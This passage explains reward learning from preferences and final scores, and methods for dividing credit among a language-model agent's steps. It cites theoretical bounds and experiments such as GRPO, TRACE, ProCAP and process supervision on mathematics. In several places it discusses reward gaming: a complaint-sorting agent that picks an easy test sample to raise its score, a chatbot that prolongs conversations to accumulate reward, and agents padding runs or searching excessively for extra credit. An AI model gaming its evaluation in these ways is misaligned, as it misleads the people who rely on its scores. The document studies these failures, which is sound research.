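Longer segments contain more actual reward, while the person's expectations still enter only once, at the end. According to Marklund and colleagues, lengthening segments is not enough, because the standard method then learns a mixture of reward and value, and even a little value can make the worst policy look best.

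Evaluating complete trajectories solves the problem for tasks that end, because nothing follows the final state for the person to anticipate. Knox and colleagues note that when chance plays no part, regret and partial return give the same choice probabilities for two segments that start in the same state and run to the end. A time limit only interrupts the task, though, so a person may still give credit to a run that stops just short of the goal. Tasks that never end, like the three-state example, have no complete trajectories to evaluate.

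People also need much longer to compare complete trajectories. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole trajectories, with less than ten times as much human effort. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) warns that complex environments may require more comparisons and longer segments, which could demand too much of people. Van Roy suggests having an AI system choose between the trajectories and give a short reason, so that a person only has to agree or disagree.

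A better model of how people choose between clips would let developers keep using short ones. Marklund and Van Roy fit two functions together, r for the person's goals and V for their expectations, then train the agent on r alone. If people actually judge by partial return, the method can set V to zero, so it loses nothing in principle. But it needs a lot of data. On a grid of only 25 squares, with simulated people who followed the model exactly, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the learned reward to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was much slower when the simulated people's expectations were stronger. Comparing only segments that end in the same state speeds up learning because the expectations cancel, but two runs seldom end in the same state in a large environment.

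Developers can also try to change how people choose. Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, told their annotators to judge only what was visible in the clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people can be trained to choose by either partial return or regret. In a different game, participants trained on partial return kept to it, while those trained on regret did no better than an untrained group, perhaps because they were tired. But choices that fit the partial-return model better did not reliably produce better reward functions. In the original game, the reward functions learned from people trained on partial return led to comparatively poor performance.

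Another approach is to score actions instead of positions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that if people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return, the algorithm learns each action's advantage under optimal play. As with ideal potential-based shaping, no action then scores above zero, so the agent cannot build up a positive score by repeating a loop. In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state would score about −1.4 per step, compared with 18.3 when the same knowledge is expressed as value.

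This protection depends on the scores being accurate. Adding 1 to the score of every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so the choices don't reveal where zero should be. But if errors push the total for some loop above zero, an agent trained on the undiscounted sum will repeat it forever. Knox and colleagues compared such agents with ones that simply took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and in 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of a task partly corrected the scores.

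### The same judgements, one step at a time

All of this damage comes from adding up the scores. Suppose the three-state agent receives value as its reward, but training reinforces each action only by the score of the state it leads to. In the intermediate state, staying scores 18.27 and moving to the goal scores 19.63, so the agent moves. In the common state, staying scores 0, while moving has a 1 in 50 chance of scoring 18.27, an average of 0.37, so the agent moves there too. It follows the intended policy throughout, as long as the person ranks the goal above the intermediate state.

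Knox and colleagues use this to explain why a common way of training chatbots works as well as it does. For systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, people compared single replies, and training treated each reply as a complete task, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 from one turn to the next. This would be hard to justify for a conversation with many turns if the resulting scores measured only immediate reward, but if people were already considering where each reply would lead, choosing the best-scoring reply at every turn is the right use of their judgements. Adding up the same scores over a whole conversation would be riskier, because if a typical reply scores above zero, the chatbot can raise its total score by keeping the conversation going, whether or not it solves the user's problem.

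## How much harder it is to learn from a single final score

Scoring only complete trajectories keeps an agent from earning reward for being in a promising position, at least in tasks that end. But the learning algorithm then gets only one number per run. If a run has 20 steps, the algorithm has to infer from these totals which of the 20 actions helped. Researchers generally expected the data needed to grow exponentially with the number of steps. Work since 2025 shows that far less data can be enough when a task meets certain conditions, and that some tasks that don't meet them do require an exponential amount.

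### Why a final score looks exponentially worse

In offline learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of past runs. Suppose each run has 20 steps, and the agent goes left or right at each one. The policy that collected the data chose each direction by a fair coin flip. The algorithm must use this data to evaluate a new policy that always goes left.

Whether it can do so depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the new policy would do. Trajectory coverage compares how often the two policies produce the same complete run, and takes the worst case:

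C_traj = the largest value, over all trajectories τ, of P_new(τ) / P_data(τ).

State-action coverage makes the same comparison for one situation and one action at a time:

C_sa = the largest value, over all steps, states s and actions a, of P_new(s, a) / P_data(s, a).

A larger number means worse coverage in both cases. Half of the runs in the data go left at any given step, so C_sa is 2. Only one run in 2²⁰ goes left every time, so C_traj is 1,048,576.

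With step rewards, the algorithm can check its estimate for each action separately, so C_sa is the number that matters. With a final score, it can only check whether its estimates add up to the right totals on the runs it has seen. A reward function could pass that check and still be wrong about a run missing from the data, which suggests the algorithm needs good trajectory coverage.

When the final score is a sum of separate scores for each step, the scores of some runs determine the scores of others. Suppose a two-step run scores 5 for left–left, 3 for left–right and 4 for right–left. Going right lowers the score by 1 point at the first step and by 2 at the second, so right–right must score 2, even if nobody has tried it. The 20-step task has over a million possible runs, but their scores depend on only 21 unknown numbers: the score for going left throughout, and the difference that going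 right makes at each step.

### Fitting step rewards to totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turned this observation into a general method. They split the data in half. On the first half, they choose the reward function r̂, from a set of candidates, that minimises

the sum over runs of [r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − observed total]²,

where H is the number of steps. They then use r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and pass the result to any offline algorithm designed for step rewards.

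For total rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the error in a policy's predicted average return is, with high probability, at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C_sa · log(|R|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound does not depend on trajectory coverage. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and keeping the error fixed over twice as many steps takes eight times as many, if C_sa does not change.

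The hard part of the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might be 0.3 too high in the first half of every run and 0.3 too low in the second half. The totals would look right, but a new policy might combine the two halves differently. Jia and colleagues deal with this in their change of trajectory measure lemma. If f(τ) is the error in the predicted total for run τ, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

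average of f(τ)² under the new policy ≤ H³ · C_sa · average of f(τ)² in the data.

The lemma relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If the error built up before a state that is common in the data varied from run to run, the error after it could not vary to match, because only the state connects the two parts of the run, and many totals would be wrong. So if the totals are right, the error before the state must be nearly the same in every run, and the error after it must nearly cancel it, whichever route the agent takes to and from the state. A new policy that passes through such states therefore also gets nearly the right total. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most C_sa times as often as they appear in the data.

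Searching for a good policy also requires data that cover every policy the optimiser might pick, because maximising predicted return tends to favour policies whose returns the fitted rewards overestimate. Jia and colleagues also analyse a more cautious method, for which the data need to cover only the best policy. This method keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across those models.

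The same approach works when people compare complete trajectories instead of scoring them, if their choices follow the usual logistic model, but the error bound gains a factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. That factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 110,000 when V is 5. When one trajectory is far better than another, people almost always choose it, so their choices provide little information about how much better it is.

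### Any policy's advantage can serve as a step reward

If developers can restart a task from any step, they can also get step rewards from the success-counting method described earlier. This method estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following some policy μ. Subtracting the value of s under μ gives the action's advantage under μ.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy μ, even a bad one, is a valid step reward. An agent that maximises the sum of these advantages also maximises the true return, because for any new policy π

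average sum of μ's advantages = average return of π − average return of μ,

and the last term is the same whatever π does. This amounts to potential-based shaping with μ's value as the potential. Estimation errors weaken the guarantee, and their effect can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

Q-functions have no such guarantee. In an example from the same paper, an agent first chooses between states b and c, and then picks a better or a worse action. In b, these actions give rewards of 1 and 0. In c, they give rewards of 2/3 and 1/2. Under the policy μ, the agent goes to b and takes the worse action in either state.

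| Run | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, then the better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c, then the better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on the sum of Q-values goes to c and loses a third of the possible return. The Q-value for going to c already includes the reward that μ would get there, and the agent is then rewarded for the next step as well. Advantages avoid this double counting, and in this example they add up to exactly the true return because μ's return is 0.

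This guarantee requires a full horizon. An agent trained one step at a time on the same advantages would go to c, because the advantage of c is 1/2 and that of b is 0. The advantage of b is low only because μ would choose badly from there. Under the optimal policy, the advantage of b would be 0 and that of c would be −1/3, so a one-step agent would correctly choose b. Myopic training therefore needs advantages from a policy that already performs well, while full-horizon training can start with those from a poor one.

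### When the agent has to collect its own data

In online learning, the agent chooses which runs to try as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difficulty of a task by its coverability, C_cov, which is the state-action coverage of the best data set anyone could collect for it. If about d parameters are enough to describe the candidate reward and value functions, their algorithm gets within ε of the best return after roughly

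C_cov · d · H³ / ε²

episodes, with total rewards again between 0 and 1. This is within a factor of about H of what a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

Fitting the rewards first and planning afterwards is no longer safe here. Chen and colleagues show why with a two-step task in which only the second action matters. The learner is choosing between two reward models:

| Reward model | First step | Action 1 at the second step | Action 2 at the second step | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
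|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that settles on the false model takes action 2 and receives 0.39, exactly as the model predicts, so it can repeat this forever without finding out that action 1 is better. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose fits rewards and values together, and among models that fit the data about equally well, it favours the one that predicts the highest return. Here that is the true model, which predicts 0.40, so the agent tries action 1 and gets the evidence that rules out the false model.

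A simpler method works when actions have predictable effects, as when a language model adds a word to its text. Each step's reward then equals Q(s, a) minus the value of the next state, so the learner can fit a single value function directly to the totals. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning in language models. Its method needs only a score for the final outcome and assigns credit to each step as part of the fitting.

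### A two-step task where the total hides the answer

Chen and colleagues also construct a task with only two steps in which a final score is exponentially worse than step rewards. The agent first chooses a direction in a space with d dimensions, and the second step's state is the chosen direction. The rewards depend on x, which measures how closely this direction matches a hidden one: x is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. In one version of the task, the average rewards are

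step 1: (1 + x + max(0, x − 2/3)) / 3
step 2: (1 − x) / 3.

| Match x | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

As x rises, the first reward goes up and the second goes down by the same amount, so the total doesn't change until the agent is very close to the hidden direction. The available directions are far enough apart that every wrong choice has the same average total, so an agent that sees only totals has to try them one after another.

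An agent that sees the step rewards can tell how close it is to the hidden direction. The second reward reveals x, apart from some noise, and measuring x for d suitably different directions is enough to work out the hidden one. This takes roughly d²/ε² episodes. If the agent sees only totals, the number of episodes grows exponentially with d, because the number of well-separated directions does. In this version there can be up to 1.5^(d/2) such directions, which is about 640 million when d is 100, while d² is only 10,000.

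This is consistent with the positive result because the task has very poor coverability. Every direction leads to its own state, so even the best data set must be spread over all of them, and C_cov equals the number of directions. Step rewards make up for this because what the agent learns from one direction also applies to the others, but adding the two rewards together destroys that information.

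### One hidden correct action per step

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (June 2026), Ren and Xie work out almost exactly how many runs offline learning needs when only a final score is available. Each step's reward ranges from 0 to 1, so totals range from 0 to H. On this scale, the bound from Jia and colleagues is about H⁵/ε² runs when coverage is good. Ren and Xie reduce this to H⁴/ε², partly by using a sharper version of the change-of-measure lemma from *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, and prove that no algorithm can do better in general. With step rewards, the known minimum is about H³/ε², so learning from a final score increases the number of runs needed by at most a factor of H.

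Their lower bound uses a task much like the left-or-right example. Each step has two actions, and the learner isn't told which one is correct. The correct action gives a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other gives (1 − Δ)/2, for a small Δ. For each run, the learner sees a noisy label that is either 0 or H, the number of steps, and that equals the true total reward on average. In a 20-step task, for example, a run with a true total of 12 gets a label of 20 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise.

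One action changes the total by only Δ, while the label typically misses the total by about H/2. Detecting the effect of one action therefore takes on the order of (H/Δ)² runs. A policy that gets a fixed share of its actions wrong loses about HΔ, so to keep the loss down to ε the learner has to detect effects as small as Δ = ε/H. Substituting this gives

(H / (ε/H))² = H⁴ / ε².

For a task with 100 steps and an acceptable loss of 10 points, that is about a million runs, ignoring constants. Learning from step rewards takes at least about 10,000 runs, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs, or more than 10³⁰. Many of the million runs are needed because the label is noisy. If the learner saw exact totals, 101 well-chosen runs would be enough to identify every correct action.

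Ren and Xie then make a run's score the product of the step rewards instead of their sum, so a run scores 1 if every action is correct and 0 otherwise. The data still come from coin flips, and state-action coverage for the best policy is still 2. But with 20 steps, a run with 19 correct actions scores the same as a run with none, and only one run in 2²⁰ scores 1. They prove that getting the expected success rate above 7/8 in every version of the task takes at least 2^(H−2) runs for H steps, or 262,144 runs for 20 steps. With step rewards, a single run would be enough, because each reward would show whether the action taken was correct and therefore which one to take next time.

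Many tasks fall between these extremes. Ren and Xie measure the difference between two candidate sets of step rewards relative to the difference in the final outcomes they produce. If different step rewards produce clearly different outcomes, and the way the rewards combine meets further conditions, the number of runs needed can still be polynomial in H.

### Which conditions decide the answer

The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. For each task, this table shows whether coverage is good and whether the final score is a sum of step rewards.

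| Task | Coverage of states and actions | Final score is a sum | Runs needed with a final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, Jia and colleagues | Good | Yes | Polynomial in H |
| Agent explores, Chen and colleagues | Good data are possible | Yes | Polynomial in H |
| Hidden direction, Chen and colleagues | Poor | Yes | Exponential in d |
| Fixed data, Ren and Xie | Good | Yes | About H⁴/ε² |
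| Every step must succeed, Ren and Xie | Good | No | Exponential in H |

The positive results also assume that the true reward function is among the candidates, or close to one of them, and some require a similar condition for value functions. They concern the number of runs needed, not the computing time. The main algorithm from Chen and colleagues requires solving an optimisation problem that is impractical at scale, so developers instead divide final scores among an agent's steps using rules that need less computation. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step feedback in experiments probably reflects the limits of such algorithms, not a lack of information in the outcomes.

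For language-model agents, coverage is the assumption most likely to fail. These agents act on their whole history, so the state near the end of a run contains almost the entire trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, when each token counts as an action, state-action coverage essentially becomes trajectory coverage. In the coin-flip task, treating the history as the state would raise C_sa from 2 to over a million. The standard bounds for step rewards also depend on C_sa, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback may still hold. But when C_sa is this large, neither bound guarantees much unless what the agent learns from one history applies to others.

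For the task where every step must succeed, a designer can write the score as a sum of step rewards by redefining the state to include the full history and giving zero reward until the last step. But the coverage coefficient C_sa then becomes 2^H, so the amount of data needed is still exponential in H.

All of these theorems also assume that the observed scores match, on average, the return the designer wants, so they don't cover manipulation. When the complaint-sorting agent picks an easy test sample, its final score rises from 0.7 to 1.0, and a regression on final scores would attribute the 0.3 increase to that choice. More data would only make this estimate more precise, and the agent would learn to pick the easy sample sooner.

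## Dividing a final score among the steps of a long agent run

The simplest way to divide a final score among the steps of a run is to give every step the same credit. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now the standard method for training language-model agents on final scores, does this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, as a variant of an older method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate the value of each position. GRPO saves memory by leaving that network out and comparing several attempts at the same task. The advantage of a run is

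(score of the run − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the winning run gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes every action in the winning run more likely and every action in the other three less likely. (Some versions calculate the standard deviation slightly differently and get +1.5 and −0.5.)

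*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rewards harmful turns in successful runs and penalises useful turns in failed ones. If the winning run included three pointless searches, each gets +1.73. If a losing run found the right document on its first search and then misread it, the search gets the same −0.58 as the misreading.

The method still works because these errors average out. Suppose a good opening search raises the agent's chance of success from 20% to 30%. 70% of the runs that begin with it still fail, and each failure trains the agent to use it less. But runs that begin with it succeed more often than runs that begin another way, so over enough runs training favours it. Distinguishing 30% from 20% with reasonable confidence takes about 150 runs with each opening.

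Averaging doesn't help when all the runs in a group get the same score, since every advantage is then zero. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight runs in a group about two-thirds of the time, and learn nothing from them. If one of the eight succeeds, that run gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half of them succeed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this to the division by the standard deviation, which enlarges advantages when nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail.

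A more detailed final score makes ties less common, but it still doesn't show which step mattered. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips using either a pass-or-fail score or one that also gave partial credit for each requirement the plan met. Partial credit raised the success rate of their largest model from 60.9% to 62.8% but lowered that of the smallest from 33.8% to 33.1%.

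### How long the runs are

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical run lengths for common benchmarks:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated housework and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
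| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In a long software run, one wrong command at turn 3 can therefore put the same negative advantage on dozens of sensible turns. Zhang also describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained on one score per run ended up repeating the same safe actions. This finding comes from a single set of experiments, and Zhang doesn't treat it as a general law about run length.

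### Estimating what each step contributed

Finer methods estimate how much each step changed the expected final score. One way is to train a value function, or critic, to predict the final score from the run so far. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after a search, the search gets +0.2, usually blended with the changes that follow it. This requires a second large network, and any error in its predictions leads to wrong credit. *VinePPO* (2024) tested PPO's critic on mathematical reasoning and found that, for most of training, it was hardly better than chance at picking the best next step. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still uses a critic to pass credit from turn to turn, then makes smaller corrections for the tokens within each turn.

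*VinePPO* replaces the critic with the success-counting method described earlier. It samples several continuations from just before a step and several from just after it, and the step's credit is the difference between their average scores. This estimates the step's advantage under the current policy, without the bias of a critic. But scoring one 64-turn software run with eight continuations before every turn takes 512 partial runs, and the estimates are still rough. If about half the continuations succeed, the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of 0.25, which is larger than most single steps could plausibly contribute. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) also notes that the method takes more compute as responses get longer. An agent's continuations also have to start from the same files, web pages and accounts, and a developer can't return a live website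 to an earlier state.

Return redistribution avoids the extra runs. RUDDER (2019) trains a model to predict a run's return from the steps taken so far, and credits each step with the change in the prediction. SPA-RL does something similar for language-model agents, using a small network that scores progress from 0 to 1 and adds very little computation. These methods estimate how much each step raises the predicted return, which may differ from how much the step helps. If an agent tends to write "this looks straightforward" at the start of easy tasks, the prediction rises when the phrase appears, and the phrase gets credit for a success it didn't cause.

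Hindsight methods assign credit after the run is over by estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In C3, one of several such methods in Zhang's survey, the credit for a turn is the actual score minus an estimate of the score with a default action in its place. A language model usually estimates how the alternative run would have gone, so the method needs few or no extra runs in the environment, but the accuracy of the credit depends on the accuracy of the model's estimate.

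Another option is to compare runs that the agent has already made. GiGPO finds states that several runs in a group reached and compares what the agent did next in each. This adds almost no computation, but it only works when states recur, and only a few runs may share each one. The results are mixed. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, trained search agents with three random seeds per method. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO scored 38.2% and GRPO 33.3% with a 32-billion-parameter model, but with an 8-billion-parameter model GiGPO scored 26.1% and GRPO 27.7%. With a third model, on the GAIA benchmark, GiGPO scored 13.3% and GRPO 34.3%. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between coarse credit and noisy credit, and adjusts the mixture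 for each decision.

Yin and colleagues' own method has the agent periodically summarise its work and cite the turns that mattered. Training gives extra credit to cited turns that match ones cited only in successful runs, and an extra penalty to those that recur only in failed runs. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.6%, compared with 32.1% for a method that used summaries without step credit. When they removed the penalty, the score fell to 26.5%. This version searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Yin and colleagues think it was probably trying to earn the extra credit.

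All these methods can only redistribute credit among actions the agent has tried. Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *SERO* that if every run in a group misses a useful action, better credit assignment can re-rank the other actions but can't supply the missing one. They save the state of a simulated environment during training, return to it later, and let a helper with privileged information continue from there, so the agent can learn from the helper's actions.

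### TRACE: credit from the probability of the right answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimate the value of every prefix without training a critic or sampling continuations. Their agents answer questions by searching for documents, opening them and looking for text inside them, and the developers know the right answer to each training question. After every tool call, TRACE gives the run so far to a frozen copy of the model that training started from, and measures the log-probability which that copy assigns to the right answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The remaining gap is

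d = 0.1 − average log-probability.

The gap is large when the right answer looks unlikely and shrinks to 0.1 when it looks certain. The value of a prefix and the credit for a tool call are then

At any point in the run, V = ln(gap at the start / gap now). The credit for a call is V after the call − V before it, which equals ln(gap before / gap after).

For example, a run's gap might fall from 4 to 2, stay at 2, and then fall to 1. A gap of 4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for each token of the answer, a gap of 2 to about 15%, and a gap of 1 to about 41%.

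| Tool call | Gap before | Gap after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that finds a relevant page | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| The same search again | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Opening the page | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |

The total is 1.39, or ln(4/1), and it would be the same without the repeated search. A detour that pushed the gap back up to 4 and then down to 2 would earn −0.69 and +0.69. These cancel because the sum telescopes again, so padding a run earns nothing. But potential-based shaping requires the value to be set to zero at the end of the run, and TRACE doesn't do this, so the credits can still change which run scores best. An agent gets credit for gathering the evidence even if it then gives the wrong answer.

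Using the ratio of the gaps instead of the difference gives more credit to progress near the answer. In one comparison from the paper, two tool calls each raised the average log-probability by about 3.55, one from −5.12 and the other from −10.66. The first got a credit of 1.18 and the second 0.41, because the first closed a much larger share of its remaining gap.

In the main experiments, Tao and colleagues multiply the credit by 0.2 and add it to the GRPO advantage. In the group that scored 1, 0, 0 and 0, a search that halved the gap in a failed run would get −0.58 + 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.44. Training still discourages the useful search, but less than it would without the credit. The effect is clearer when every run in the group fails, because the GRPO advantage is then zero and the credit for each tool call is the only signal.

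#### Where padding pays again

The one-step credit can miss delayed effects. For example, a search may only return a list of links, and the gap falls when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore takes a weighted average of the credits for each call and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. It also gives the last few calls a share of the run's GRPO advantage. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the credits in this version no longer telescope exactly.

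With the three-step credit, leaving out the share of the final score, the three calls in the run above earn 0.47, 0.31 and 0.69. The repeated search earns 0.31 because a useful call follows it, and it raises the total from 1.39 to 1.47. An idle call at the start raises the total more, to 1.80 if the gap goes 4, 4, 2, 1. These gains are limited, because a useful call adds credit to at most the two calls before it, and such a call still earns more than an idle one in its place. But the claim that redundant calls earn nothing is true only of the one-step credit, and the reported agents trained with the three-step version.

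#### Results

Tao and colleagues compared agents that used the same tools, questions and final reward:

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, average of four benchmarks | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| 30-billion-parameter model, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| 30-billion-parameter model, average of four benchmarks | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

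Outcome-only training accounts for about four fifths of the rise from 7.2 to 35.6, and step credit adds the last 5.6 points. TRACE beat GRPO on all four benchmarks with both models, so the overall gain is unlikely to be luck.

The ablations changed one part of the method at a time on the smaller model. Their results are less certain because each comes from a single training run. Credit based on the plain difference in log-probability scored 32.4, and the log-ratio version scored 35.5. Looking ahead a moderate number of calls gave 34.7 and 35.6, but the longest look-ahead gave 28.9, below GRPO. Increasing the weight on the step credit first raised the score from 33.6 to 35.6, then lowered it to 31.1. For comparison, the spread between seeds in Yin and colleagues' BrowseComp-Plus experiments was 0.7 to 4.6 points, on a test of only 83 questions. The drop to 28.9 is probably real, but the closest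 variants may be ranked in the wrong order.

Tao and colleagues also show how credit was divided among the steps of individual runs. In one successful run of seven tool calls and a final answer, four fifths of the total went to the sixth call, a reworded search that brought up the answer. In a failed run, the agent had to count how many of three women shared a surname. It searched a page for the name, got no matches and answered zero, when the right answer was two. That search received the largest penalty, although searching was reasonable and the mistake was relying on an incomplete page.

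The method needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would apply directly to a software fix across several files, because many different fixes may be equally good.

### When the log can't show whether an action helped

A change in a forecast, or in the probability of an answer, does not necessarily measure an action's effect. Zhang proves that a text log may not even show whether the effect was positive or negative.

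The proof uses a hidden coin flip, which a website can stand in for. The site shows visitors one of two layouts at random. An agent that works from screenshots uses the menu when it sees layout A and the search box when it sees layout B, and it always succeeds. The log records which one it used and whether it succeeded, but not the layout. Two explanations fit:

- The menu works in both layouts, and the search box works only in B. Choosing the menu then raises the average chance of success from 50% to 100%.
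- The search box works in both layouts, and the menu works only in A. Choosing the menu then lowers the chance from 100% to 50%.

Both explanations predict exactly the same log, so no method that uses only the log can tell them apart, however many runs it contains.

A developer who can restore the website to its state just before the choice can answer the question by trying both actions from there. Zhang shows that the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if everything after the choice follows the same rules in both branches. The answer still depends on which alternative action the developer picks and how the agent continues.

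The result is less of a problem for an agent's own training runs than it may seem. If the agent chooses partly at random, and its choice depends only on text in the log, the choice can't be related to the hidden layout, and comparing outcomes is fair. But the comparison needs runs in which the agent took different actions after the same history, and long histories rarely repeat. Logs also leave out things the agent saw. For instance, ProCAP's judge model is given at most five earlier turns. Only 10 of the 42 methods Zhang examined most closely were explicitly designed to handle this kind of missing information.

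### Accurate credit for the wrong result

Even a perfect estimate of each step's contribution measures only how much that step contributed to the score. Under GRPO, the complaint-sorting agent would eventually learn to pick the easy test sample, and precise step credit would reward that choice directly.

TRACE has this weakness too. If the answer key is wrong, a search that finds the true answer can make the listed answer look less likely and therefore get negative credit.

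ProCAP takes its step scores from a judge model that compares each turn with the task's requirements, without access to later turns. In one example, a user asks an agent to remove a song from every playlist. The agent deletes it from one playlist but overlooks another that it has already seen. The turn scores −0.1, which combines +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for ignoring information the agent already had. If a turn breaks a core requirement, its score before adjustment for the group's average can't exceed −0.9, however much progress it makes. Zhong and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of 4.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 9.9 points with a 9-billion-parameter one. A judge like this could give the easy test sample a lower score. But ProCAP adds the judge's scores to the GRPO advantage, so, as with summed step scores, the agent may still get a higher total by using the easy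 sample.

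## Process and outcome supervision in mathematical reasoning: what the experiments found

Most experiments that compare step scores with final scores use mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check each line of working. The model only writes text, so it can't pick its own test data or change how someone will judge it later. These experiments can measure how well a model learns sound reasoning from each kind of score, and what happens when it trains against a step scorer that makes mistakes.

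### The first comparisons, 2022 and 2023

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two methods. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one step that human annotators judged wrong.

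One version of the model wrote many solutions and learned to imitate those that reached the correct answer, so its only feedback was whether its answers were right. Another version learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the data set, which counts as process supervision because the training covers every step. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or one of two learned scorers chose one. The outcome scorer had learned to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. The process scorer had learned from people who marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

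| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| From final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| From human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| From human solutions | Process scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 |
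| From the outcome scorer's ratings | Outcome scorer | 13.8 | 5.5 |

Process and outcome supervision gave similar final answers but very different rates of faulty reasoning. These rates are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% rate, for example, would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

The model in the last row made far fewer reasoning errors than the models trained directly on final answers. This is surprising because it was given only five human solutions, as examples in its prompt, and nobody labelled its steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome scorer's predictions agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They warned that this might be specific to GSM8K.

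In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for process supervision, using harder problems, a stronger model and much more feedback than earlier work. People labelled about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Most of the labelling stopped at the first mistake. A model based on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels, and it scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When this scorer chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

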